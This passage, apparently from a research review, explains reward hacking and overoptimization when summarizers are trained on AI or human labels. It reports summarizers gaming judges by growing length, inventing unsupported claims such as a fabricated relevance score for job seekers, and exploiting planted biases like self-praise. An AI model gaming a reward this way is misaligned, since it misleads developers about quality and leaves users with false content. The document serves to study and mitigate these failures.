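The final reward model did well on ordinary tests. For example, when the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it preferred the correct version 97.2% of the time. But it was also biased toward length. When an improved version of a summary was shorter, the model chose it much less often than people did. Good results on most tests can hide this kind of weakness, and a summarizer can exploit it on every post by writing more.

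Training can greatly amplify a slight preference in the labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained summarizers on the same Reddit data. In the human comparisons, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more from the post. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled both the length of the summaries and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post.

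### What changes with AI labels

A reward model trained on AI labels can learn the labeler's consistent mistakes and add its own, although it may average out some random ones. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on labels from PaLM 2 XS and another on labels from PaLM 2 L. The first matched human raters' choices slightly more often than its training labels did, while the second matched them less often than its labels did. Both comparisons are approximate because the team tested the labels and the reward models on different pairs of summaries.

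Direct scoring removes the reward model and its errors, but the labeler then has to score every summary generated during training. In the Google experiment, that would have been more than 900,000 summaries. If one summary in 10,000 contained a phrase that the labeler overrates, the phrase would appear about 90 times even without reinforcement, and each high score would make it more common.

Lee's team suspected that reward hacking caused the stray periods and spaces at the end of the Google summaries. They appeared with both human and AI labels, so the AI labeler can't be the only cause. They were also easy to spot and remove, unlike a false claim that the labeler rates as accurate.

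### Errors the labeler cannot detect

Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 false claims, and the AI labeler can detect 60 of them. Training cuts those 60 to 6 but leaves the other 40, because they never lower the summarizer's reward.

| | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims the labeler can detect | 60 | 6 | 90% |
| False claims it cannot detect | 40 | 40 | 0% |
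| All false claims | 100 | 46 | 54% |
| Share of false claims it cannot detect | 40% | 87% | – |

The summaries have improved a lot, but a developer who relies on the labeler will think they have improved much more. Knowing the labeler's miss rate doesn't help if the developer measured it before training. The labeler used to catch 60% of false claims, so finding 6 after training would suggest a total of about 10. The actual total is 46, and the labeler now misses 87% of them.

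This happens even if the summarizer doesn't learn to exploit the labeler. It gets worse if training also replaces some detectable false claims with ones that the labeler misses. With 30 such replacements, the summaries would contain 76 false claims, but the labeler would still report a 90% reduction.

Roit's team found a similar pattern in its entailment experiment. With the weaker KL penalty, the share of unsupported summaries fell by 85% according to the classifier but by only 40% according to raters. The raters applied a stricter standard, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the classifier still greatly overstated the improvement.

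### Summaries that oversold job seekers

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to summarize LinkedIn members' records, each about 5,000 tokens of profile information, searches and job applications. A much larger model read the summary and a job posting and predicted whether the member would apply. The reward depended on whether the prediction matched what the member had done, a factual check that most model judges' scores lack.

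The summarizer exploited the evaluator anyway. Its summaries grew so quickly that the team stopped the first run early. Asking for two or three sentences slowed the growth without ending it, so the team added a penalty for summaries of more than 150 tokens:

penalty = 0.00001 · (n − 150)²

A length penalty kept the summaries at about 150 tokens. It takes 0.1 points off a summary of 250 tokens and 0.9 off one of 450.

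The summarizer also added a paragraph of jobs the member might like, which the records did not always support, so the team gave a reward of −1 to any summary with more than one paragraph. One summary stated that the member's relevance score for certain jobs was "extremely high", although the records contained no such score.

That claim came from a version of the system that rewarded the evaluator's confidence:

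R = (2y − 1) · [log P(yes) − log P(no)]

Here y is 1 if the member applied for the job and 0 if not, and P(yes) and P(no) are the evaluator's probabilities for the two answers. Arora's team suggests that this reward favored a few decisive details over a balanced summary. The limits on the reward may also have contributed. The team kept it between −4 and 6, and members had applied in half of the training cases. A summary that makes the evaluator nearly certain of "yes" therefore scores 6 when the member applied and −4 when the member did not. Overselling every member would average 1 point, compared with 0 for summaries that leave the evaluator undecided.

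A separate judge, GPT-o1, rated these summaries 84.7% accurate and 75% concise. When the reward depended only on whether the prediction was right, it rated the summaries 89.5% accurate and 94% concise. That version also worked best in practice, improving LinkedIn's own predictions of which jobs members would click on. Twenty LinkedIn employees rated the summaries of their own records 4.05 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

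The fixes worked because people could see the problem. A developer can plot summary length during training, but false claims that the labeler misses do not show up in its scores.

### Weak judges and strong judges

The true quality of a text is usually unknown, which makes overoptimization hard to study. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) solved this by adding a known bias to a model judge. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer normally, and the system then added 0.5 points if the answer had a particular feature, such as praise for itself. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on the total while tracking the original score.

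In six of eight runs, the total kept climbing while the original score stalled or fell. On a medical benchmark, training without a planted bias raised the small model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478 of training. It started sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because ordinary training was making that feature more common. Summarizers may therefore exploit a judge's bias toward length very early, since longer summaries often cover more.

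Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested judges with their natural biases. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, with rewards from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The judge marked each rubric criterion as met or not met. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured how many all three of the other models rejected.

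| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

That judge had an agreement of 82.9%, but by the end of training most of its new medical credits were wrong, according to the panel. The strong judge made about one seventh as many mistakes, but of the same kinds. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. A judge of summaries could make this mistake with a criterion such as "reports the main result and the failed replication".

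A judge that correctly applies an incomplete rubric can still reward worse answers. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical answers from the model trained with the strong judge to those from the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

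About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward including something. A list of key facts used to judge summaries has the same imbalance, unless the reward also penalizes false claims and useless sentences. No people compared the answers in this experiment, so the verdicts the panel gave without a rubric could also be wrong.

### Which remedies work?

A KL penalty limits overoptimization by limiting how far training moves the summarizer from the baseline, whether the change is good or bad. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the penalty in a simulation of instruction following, with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. With one small reward model, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and this sacrificed much of the possible improvement. The penalty also doesn't discourage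 false claims that the baseline already makes, such as the 40 in the example above, because repeating them doesn't move the summarizer away from the baseline.

Coste's team did better with an ensemble of five reward models, trained on the same labels with different random seeds. Suppose the five models score a response 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0. The average is 1.6, which is still inflated by one model's mistake. Using the lowest score gives 0.9. Another rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The variance here is 1.44, so a multiplier of 0.5 gives a reward of 1.6 − 0.72, or 0.88. With either of these conservative rules, a KL penalty weight of just 0.01 prevented overoptimization without a notable loss in performance.

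Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with real human labels. They built one kind of ensemble from reward models that differed only in fine-tuning, and another from models they had also pretrained separately. In best-of-n selection on Reddit posts, a larger reward model rated the chosen summaries above those from the baseline 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with the first kind of ensemble and 90% with the second. But the doubling in length and the copying described above occurred with the second kind, because all five models rewarded both. When the reward was for faithfulness, every model in the ensemble gave higher scores to short summaries with fewer numbers, and combining the models helped little.

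The two studies probably differ because their labels contain different kinds of errors. Coste's team reversed 25% of its labels at random, so that noise contained no consistent mistake for all five models to learn. Human raters and AI labelers both have consistent preferences. Five reward models trained on one AI labeler's output will all learn to accept the false claims that it consistently misses. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less compute, in which the models share most of their parameters, but these are no better protected against mistakes in the labels.

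Fresh labels keep a reward model up to date, but they don't correct a judge's consistent mistakes. The judges in the experiments by Arora, Wang and Mahmoud scored new outputs throughout training, and the models still learned to exploit them. Over-optimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) studies it in DPO and related methods, using Reddit summaries among its tests, and describes length exploitation as a common pattern.

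Some newer methods change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the list varies during training. Neither method would help with a false claim that the judge accepts under every criterion.

Evaluating with a different judge can reveal overoptimization but not prevent it. Eisenstein's team first evaluated its summarizers with a larger reward model trained on the same human labels as the smaller ones. Evaluation with PaLM 2 L, which had not been trained on those labels, revealed more reward hacking. In Mahmoud's experiments, the panel's score peaked around the middle of training, but the weak judge's score gave no reason to stop because it was still at or near its highest when training ended.

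*Rubric Dropout* grades the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's score rises while the other judge's falls, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. A judge that always scores half a point too high can't produce this pattern through that bias alone, because a constant error doesn't change whether scores rise or fall. But if both judges overrate length, both scores will rise as the summaries get longer, and the comparison won't reveal the problem.

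The second judge therefore needs to make different mistakes from the first. In the example with 46 remaining false claims, a judge that detects the same 6 and half of the other 40 would find 26. It would still miss 20, but its count would show the developer that the labeler's count of 6 was far too low.

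## Can a few human judgments correct or guide many AI labels?

The simplest way to combine human and AI labels is to put both in one training set, but this did not help in the Google experiment. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on OpenAI's human labels together with labels from PaLM 2 L. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT baseline's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant. In a direct comparison of the two summarizers, the one trained on mixed labels won 48% of the time.

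The experiment already had a full set of human labels, so AI labels of similar quality added little. Lee and colleagues suggest two other combinations, which they did not test. A developer could buy many more AI labels than human ones, or train on AI labels first and then collect human preferences on the new model's summaries.

Mixing human labels with AI labels dilutes the AI labeler's bias without removing it. Suppose people choose the longer summary in 55% of pairs and the AI labeler chooses it in 70%. In a training set with 1,000 human labels and 10,000 AI labels, the longer summary is preferred in 68.6% of pairs. To get more from the human labels, a developer can choose which pairs people judge, or use their judgments to measure the AI labeler's bias.

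### Sending people the doubtful pairs

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o label every pair of Reddit summaries and then looked for the labels most likely to be wrong. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and used it to score the same pairs:

Δ = r(x, y_AI) − r(x, y_other)

Here y_AI is the summary GPT-4o chose and y_other is the one it rejected. The reward model learns the patterns that most of the labels follow. Δ is large and positive when a label fits those patterns and negative when it contradicts them.

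When the researchers sort the pairs by Δ, the resulting curve bends sharply in two places, which they call the elbow and the knee. Suppose that the elbow is at a Δ of 3 and the knee at 0.5. The method then treats the pairs like this:

| Δ | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 3 | Keep the AI label |
| 0.5 to 3 | Keep some AI labels, leaving out those closest to the knee |
| −3 to 0.5 | Ask people, starting from −3 |
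| Below −3 | Reverse the AI label without asking anyone |

The team trains a new reward model on the human labels and the trusted AI labels, then repeats the process. The training set includes each human label four times so that the AI labels do not outweigh the human ones. The team works on a random quarter of the data, and people judge 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset, in each round. The final reward model then relabels all 93,000 pairs for DPO.

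Human labels for 7% of the data, about 6,500 pairs, raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each of these labels raised accuracy about five times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair. In a test starting from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy from 74.7% to 83.7%. Without the repetition and the filtering of doubtful AI labels, the same number of human labels raised it only to 76.0%, which fits the poor result of plain mixing.

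The team then trained summarizers on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their output with the SFT baseline's.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, GPT-4o as labeler | Win rate, GPT-4o mini as labeler |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| AI labels, plus human labels on random pairs | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| AI labels, plus human labels on selected pairs | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Human labels only | 60.2% | 60.2% |

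The selected labels did better than all the others, including a full set of human labels. Xu and colleagues think this is because their method filters out noisy labels. But with 4,000 test posts, chance could explain differences of up to about two points, so the lead over human labels is uncertain. The improvement over GPT-4o mini's own labels is much clearer.

Xu and colleagues reused OpenAI's existing labels as their "human" judgments instead of collecting new ones, and reversed the 20% that a reward model trained on the full set disagreed with. The reversals make the labels unusually easy for another reward model to predict, which may help explain how the method reached 88.0% accuracy when Google's reward model, trained entirely on human labels, reached only 79.3% on unedited choices. A developer with only a few human labels could not clean them this way. With the original labels, the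 human-only win rate was 59.4%, almost the same as GPT-4o's 59.2%, so human correction had little to improve on this task.

The selection rule also misses consistent bias. If the AI labeler nearly always prefers longer summaries, the reward model learns that preference and gives those labels a large positive Δ, so they count as trusted. The method may even reverse a correct label that favors a shorter summary, because that label contradicts the pattern. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the trusted labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 93 pairs here. That is enough to reveal a labeler that gets the task badly wrong, but it could easily miss a moderate bias.

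Statisticians have other rules for choosing pairs. The April 2026 review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* explains that, for a simple reward model, the information in a comparison depends on p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that a rater picks the first summary, and on how much the summaries differ in the features the reward model uses. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.05 when p is 0.95, the even choice gives roughly five times as much information if the feature differences are equal. A label on two nearly identical summaries teaches the model almost nothing, even though the choice between them is even.

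The choice of rater matters too. Some methods give each rater j a reliability β_j and model the chance of choosing summary A over summary B as σ(β_j[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]). If A's score is one point higher, a rater with reliability 2 picks A 88% of the time, and a rater with reliability 0.5 picks A 62% of the time. The review notes that many of these methods assume a rater is equally reliable on every subject. This would be a poor assumption for a clinician who judges summaries of both medical papers and court rulings.

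### Measuring the AI labeler's bias

People can also judge a random sample of pairs to find out how far off the AI labels are on average. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer summarizer A to summarizer B. An AI labeler compares their summaries of many thousands of posts and picks A 71% of the time. Raters then judge a random 500 of these pairs and prefer A on 330 (66%), while the AI labeler picked A on 355 (71%). The AI labeler overstates the preference for A by 5 points, and subtracting these from its overall 71% gives a corrected estimate of 66%.

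This method is called prediction-powered inference, and its formula is

corrected win rate = (1/N) Σ f_i + (1/n) Σ (h_i − f_i)

The first sum covers the N pairs that only the AI labeler judged, and the second covers the n audited pairs. For each pair, f_i is 1 if the AI labeler preferred A and 0 if it preferred B, and h_i is the rater's choice, coded the same way.

The audit is only a sample, so the correction has a margin of error. If the AI labeler has judged enough pairs to make its own sampling error negligible, the 95% margin is

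1.96 · √[(d − b²)/n]

where d is the share of pairs on which the AI labeler and the rater disagree, and b is the measured bias. PaLM 2 L disagreed with raters on 22% of the pairs in Google's test. With d at 0.22 and b at 0.05, the margin is about 4 points for 500 audited pairs and 13 points for 50.

The AI labels add almost no precision here. The 500 human judgments alone would give an estimate of 66% with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The correction removes the AI labeler's bias, but because the AI and human judgments disagree 22% of the time, it adds back nearly as much random error as the AI labels remove.

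A better version gives the AI labels less weight. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a general form that adjusts the human result by λ times the difference between the AI labeler's results on the large set and on the audited pairs. The plain correction sets λ to 1. In this example, the best value is about 0.52, which reduces the margin to 3.6 points. The table shows how much the benefit depends on disagreement, for 500 audited pairs and the same win rates of 71% and 66%.

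| Disagreement | Margin, plain correction | Margin, best weight | Human labels needed for the same margin without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 points | 2.6 points | about 1,250 |
| 22% | 4.1 points | 3.6 points | about 660 |
| 34% | 5.1 points | 4.1 points | about 520 |

At 34% disagreement, the plain correction is less precise than ignoring the AI labels. Even with the best weight, thousands of AI labels improve precision about as much as 20 extra human labels would.

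The audited pairs must be a random sample, or the developer must adjust for how they were chosen. Auditing only the doubtful pairs that Xu's method sends to people would make the AI labeler look far less reliable than it is on the whole dataset.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach that is useful for judgments of single summaries. It corrects for two kinds of error separately by including the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in the estimate. Suppose a judge approves 95% of faithful summaries and 40% of unfaithful ones. If it approves 80% of a new batch, the share that is faithful is (0.80 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or about 73%.

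Those rates have to be measured on material similar to what the judge will label. If the judge wrongly approves 70% of unfaithful summaries when the source is long, the same calculation puts the share of faithful summaries at (0.80 − 0.70)/(0.95 − 0.70), or 40%. A developer who measured the judge on short posts would greatly overestimate the quality of summaries of long reports. The paper has a version of its method for judges whose accuracy varies across the test set, but it still requires some information about the judge's performance on each kind of text.

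### Correcting the training itself

A corrected win rate helps a developer compare finished summarizers, but the biased labels have already shaped the training. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* applies the same idea to DPO's loss:

corrected loss = average loss on AI labels − average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The second average covers the audited pairs. The two losses cancel where the rater and the AI labeler agree. Where they disagree, the difference is −d, where d is now DPO's score gap in favor of the AI labeler's choice. Subtracting this difference adds d to the loss, so training moves the summarizer away from that choice.

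When few pairs are audited, each disagreement between the human and AI labels has a large influence. If a developer has 10,000 AI labels and 100 audited pairs, one audited pair counts 100 times as much as one AI-labeled pair, so a single careless rater could seriously distort the results.

The method also reweights the audited pairs if they came from a different summarizer than the AI-labeled pairs. Each audited pair's weight depends on how much more likely its summaries are under the summarizer that wrote the AI-labeled pairs than under the one that wrote the audited pairs. These weights can become extreme, and a few pairs can then dominate the correction. For example, if every token of a 40-token summary is 10% more likely under one summarizer than the other, the whole summary is about 45 times more likely. The paper's theory assumes that the weights stay within fixed limits.

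In a test on writing positive film reviews, the corrected method beat the SFT baseline 93.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% for ordinary DPO on mixed labels and 96.1% for DPO on entirely correct labels. On Reddit summaries, the corrected method beat ordinary DPO and came close to training on human labels alone. But the simulated AI labels contained random errors, not a consistent preference for length or style. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries and supplied the "human" labels for the film reviews. *DeDPO* (2026) reports that a similar correction for image generators matched or exceeded training on human labels alone.

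Frankel and colleagues point out a cost of removing all the bias. Unless the AI and human labels are perfectly correlated, the random error that remains depends on the number of human labels, and no quantity of AI labels can reduce it further. Their method, ABC-Align, accepts some bias in exchange for less random error. In the ideal case, with unlimited AI labels, the share of the bias to remove is

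a = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the bias, n is the number of human labels, and S is the variance in human judgments that the AI labels cannot predict. The formula is for updates during training, but it also applies to the win-rate example, where B is 0.05 and S is about 0.17. With 50 audited pairs, a is 0.42, so the best estimate moves 42% of the way from 71% to 66%, to about 69%. Its typical error is 3.8 points, compared with 5.8 for the best unbiased estimate and 5 for the AI labels alone. With 500 audited pairs, a rises to 0.88 and the estimate is close to the fully corrected one.

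Nobody knows B in advance. During training, ABC-Align uses the same scarce human labels to estimate the quantities it needs. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier correction methods, but their largest preference experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, rather than human judgments of summaries.

### When one judgment takes five hours

These methods reduce the number of human judgments but not the time each one takes. A rater needs about five hours to read a source of 100,000 tokens. Auditing 500 pairs, each with its own source, would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Auditing 50 pairs would take about six weeks, but the margin of error would be 13 points, too wide to distinguish most of the summarizers that earlier experiments compared.

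A rater can save time by judging several pairs from the same source. Judging ten pairs from each of 50 sources gives 500 judgments and takes about 250 hours of reading. But these judgments are not independent, because a rater who misunderstands a source may misjudge all ten of its pairs. If the AI labeler's errors within each source have a correlation of 0.2, the 500 pairs give only as much information as about 180 independent ones, and the plain correction's margin of error rises from 4 points to nearly 7.

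AI labels also help less with long sources, where model judges are less accurate. LongReward, which scores responses to long documents in parts, disagreed with people on about 34% of pairs. At that rate of disagreement, AI labels barely improved the estimate in the table above.

All of these corrections also treat the rater's choice as correct, so they don't fix errors that a tired rater and the AI labeler both miss.

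### Giving raters shorter texts

A developer can make each human judgment easier instead of asking for fewer judgments. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarize each passage of a book, then summarize groups of those summaries, and continue until one summary remained. This way, people could judge summaries of short passages.

Suppose a source has 75,000 words and each summary is a tenth as long as its input. The model divides the source into 100 passages of 750 words and writes 75 words about each. The resulting 7,500 words make ten new passages, and the summaries of those make one last passage, which the model also summarizes. This takes 111 summaries. A rater can read any one passage and two competing summaries of it in less than four minutes, even if the passage comes from the middle of a long book.

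Judging only a sample of the steps saves time. Checking all 111 would take nearly seven hours, longer than reading the book once. Because the same model carries out every step, labels on a few steps from many books can train it without anyone reading a whole book.

A final summary can be bad even when the short summaries it is built from are good. If an important fact has a 90% chance of surviving each of three stages, it has only a 73% chance of surviving all three. A rater who sees only one passage from chapter 2 may also reasonably prefer a summary that leaves out a small remark, even though that remark explains the ending. In the later stages, raters compare a summary with other summaries, so they cannot notice a false claim introduced at the start. A developer still needs some people who have read whole books to judge the final summaries.

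### Showing raters possible flaws

A model can also help raters by pointing out problems for them to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. A useful critique is specific. If the model writes that a summary omits the failed replication reported on page 212, the rater can turn to that page and decide whether the criticism is fair.

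Model-written critiques are especially valuable for omissions, which are hard to notice without help. Suppose that raters alone would find 30 of 100 serious flaws and that a model correctly points out 60. If the two sets overlap only by chance, raters who use the critiques and also search for themselves could find 72. If they rely only on the critiques, they will find at most 60.

The UniSumEval annotators had similar help, and it made them agree with each other much more. This agreement doesn't show that they became more accurate, because a mistaken explanation can mislead everyone who reads it. A better test is to plant known flaws in summaries and count how many of the flaws raters find with and without critiques.

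A model may also recognize a flaw without mentioning it in a critique. Researchers can test this by asking the same model both to decide whether a summary is flawed and to write a criticism that a person can verify. If it correctly identifies 70 flawed summaries but writes valid criticisms of only 50, raters get no valid criticism of the other 20. Mukherjee and Sitaram found related evidence in tests on misleading pairs of answers, where the models' internal activations contained information that their choices did not reflect. Those tests did not involve critiques or summaries, and they do not show that the models deliberately concealed anything.

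Help from a model can also distort an audit. In the example of 500 audited pairs, if raters see the AI labeler's verdicts and adopt them in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, the measured bias falls from 5 points to 2.5, so the corrected win rate is 68.5% instead of 66%. The margin of error also shrinks, from about 4 points to 3, which makes the less accurate estimate look more precise. A developer can detect this by having other raters judge a random part of the audit without help, though those judgments take much longer.
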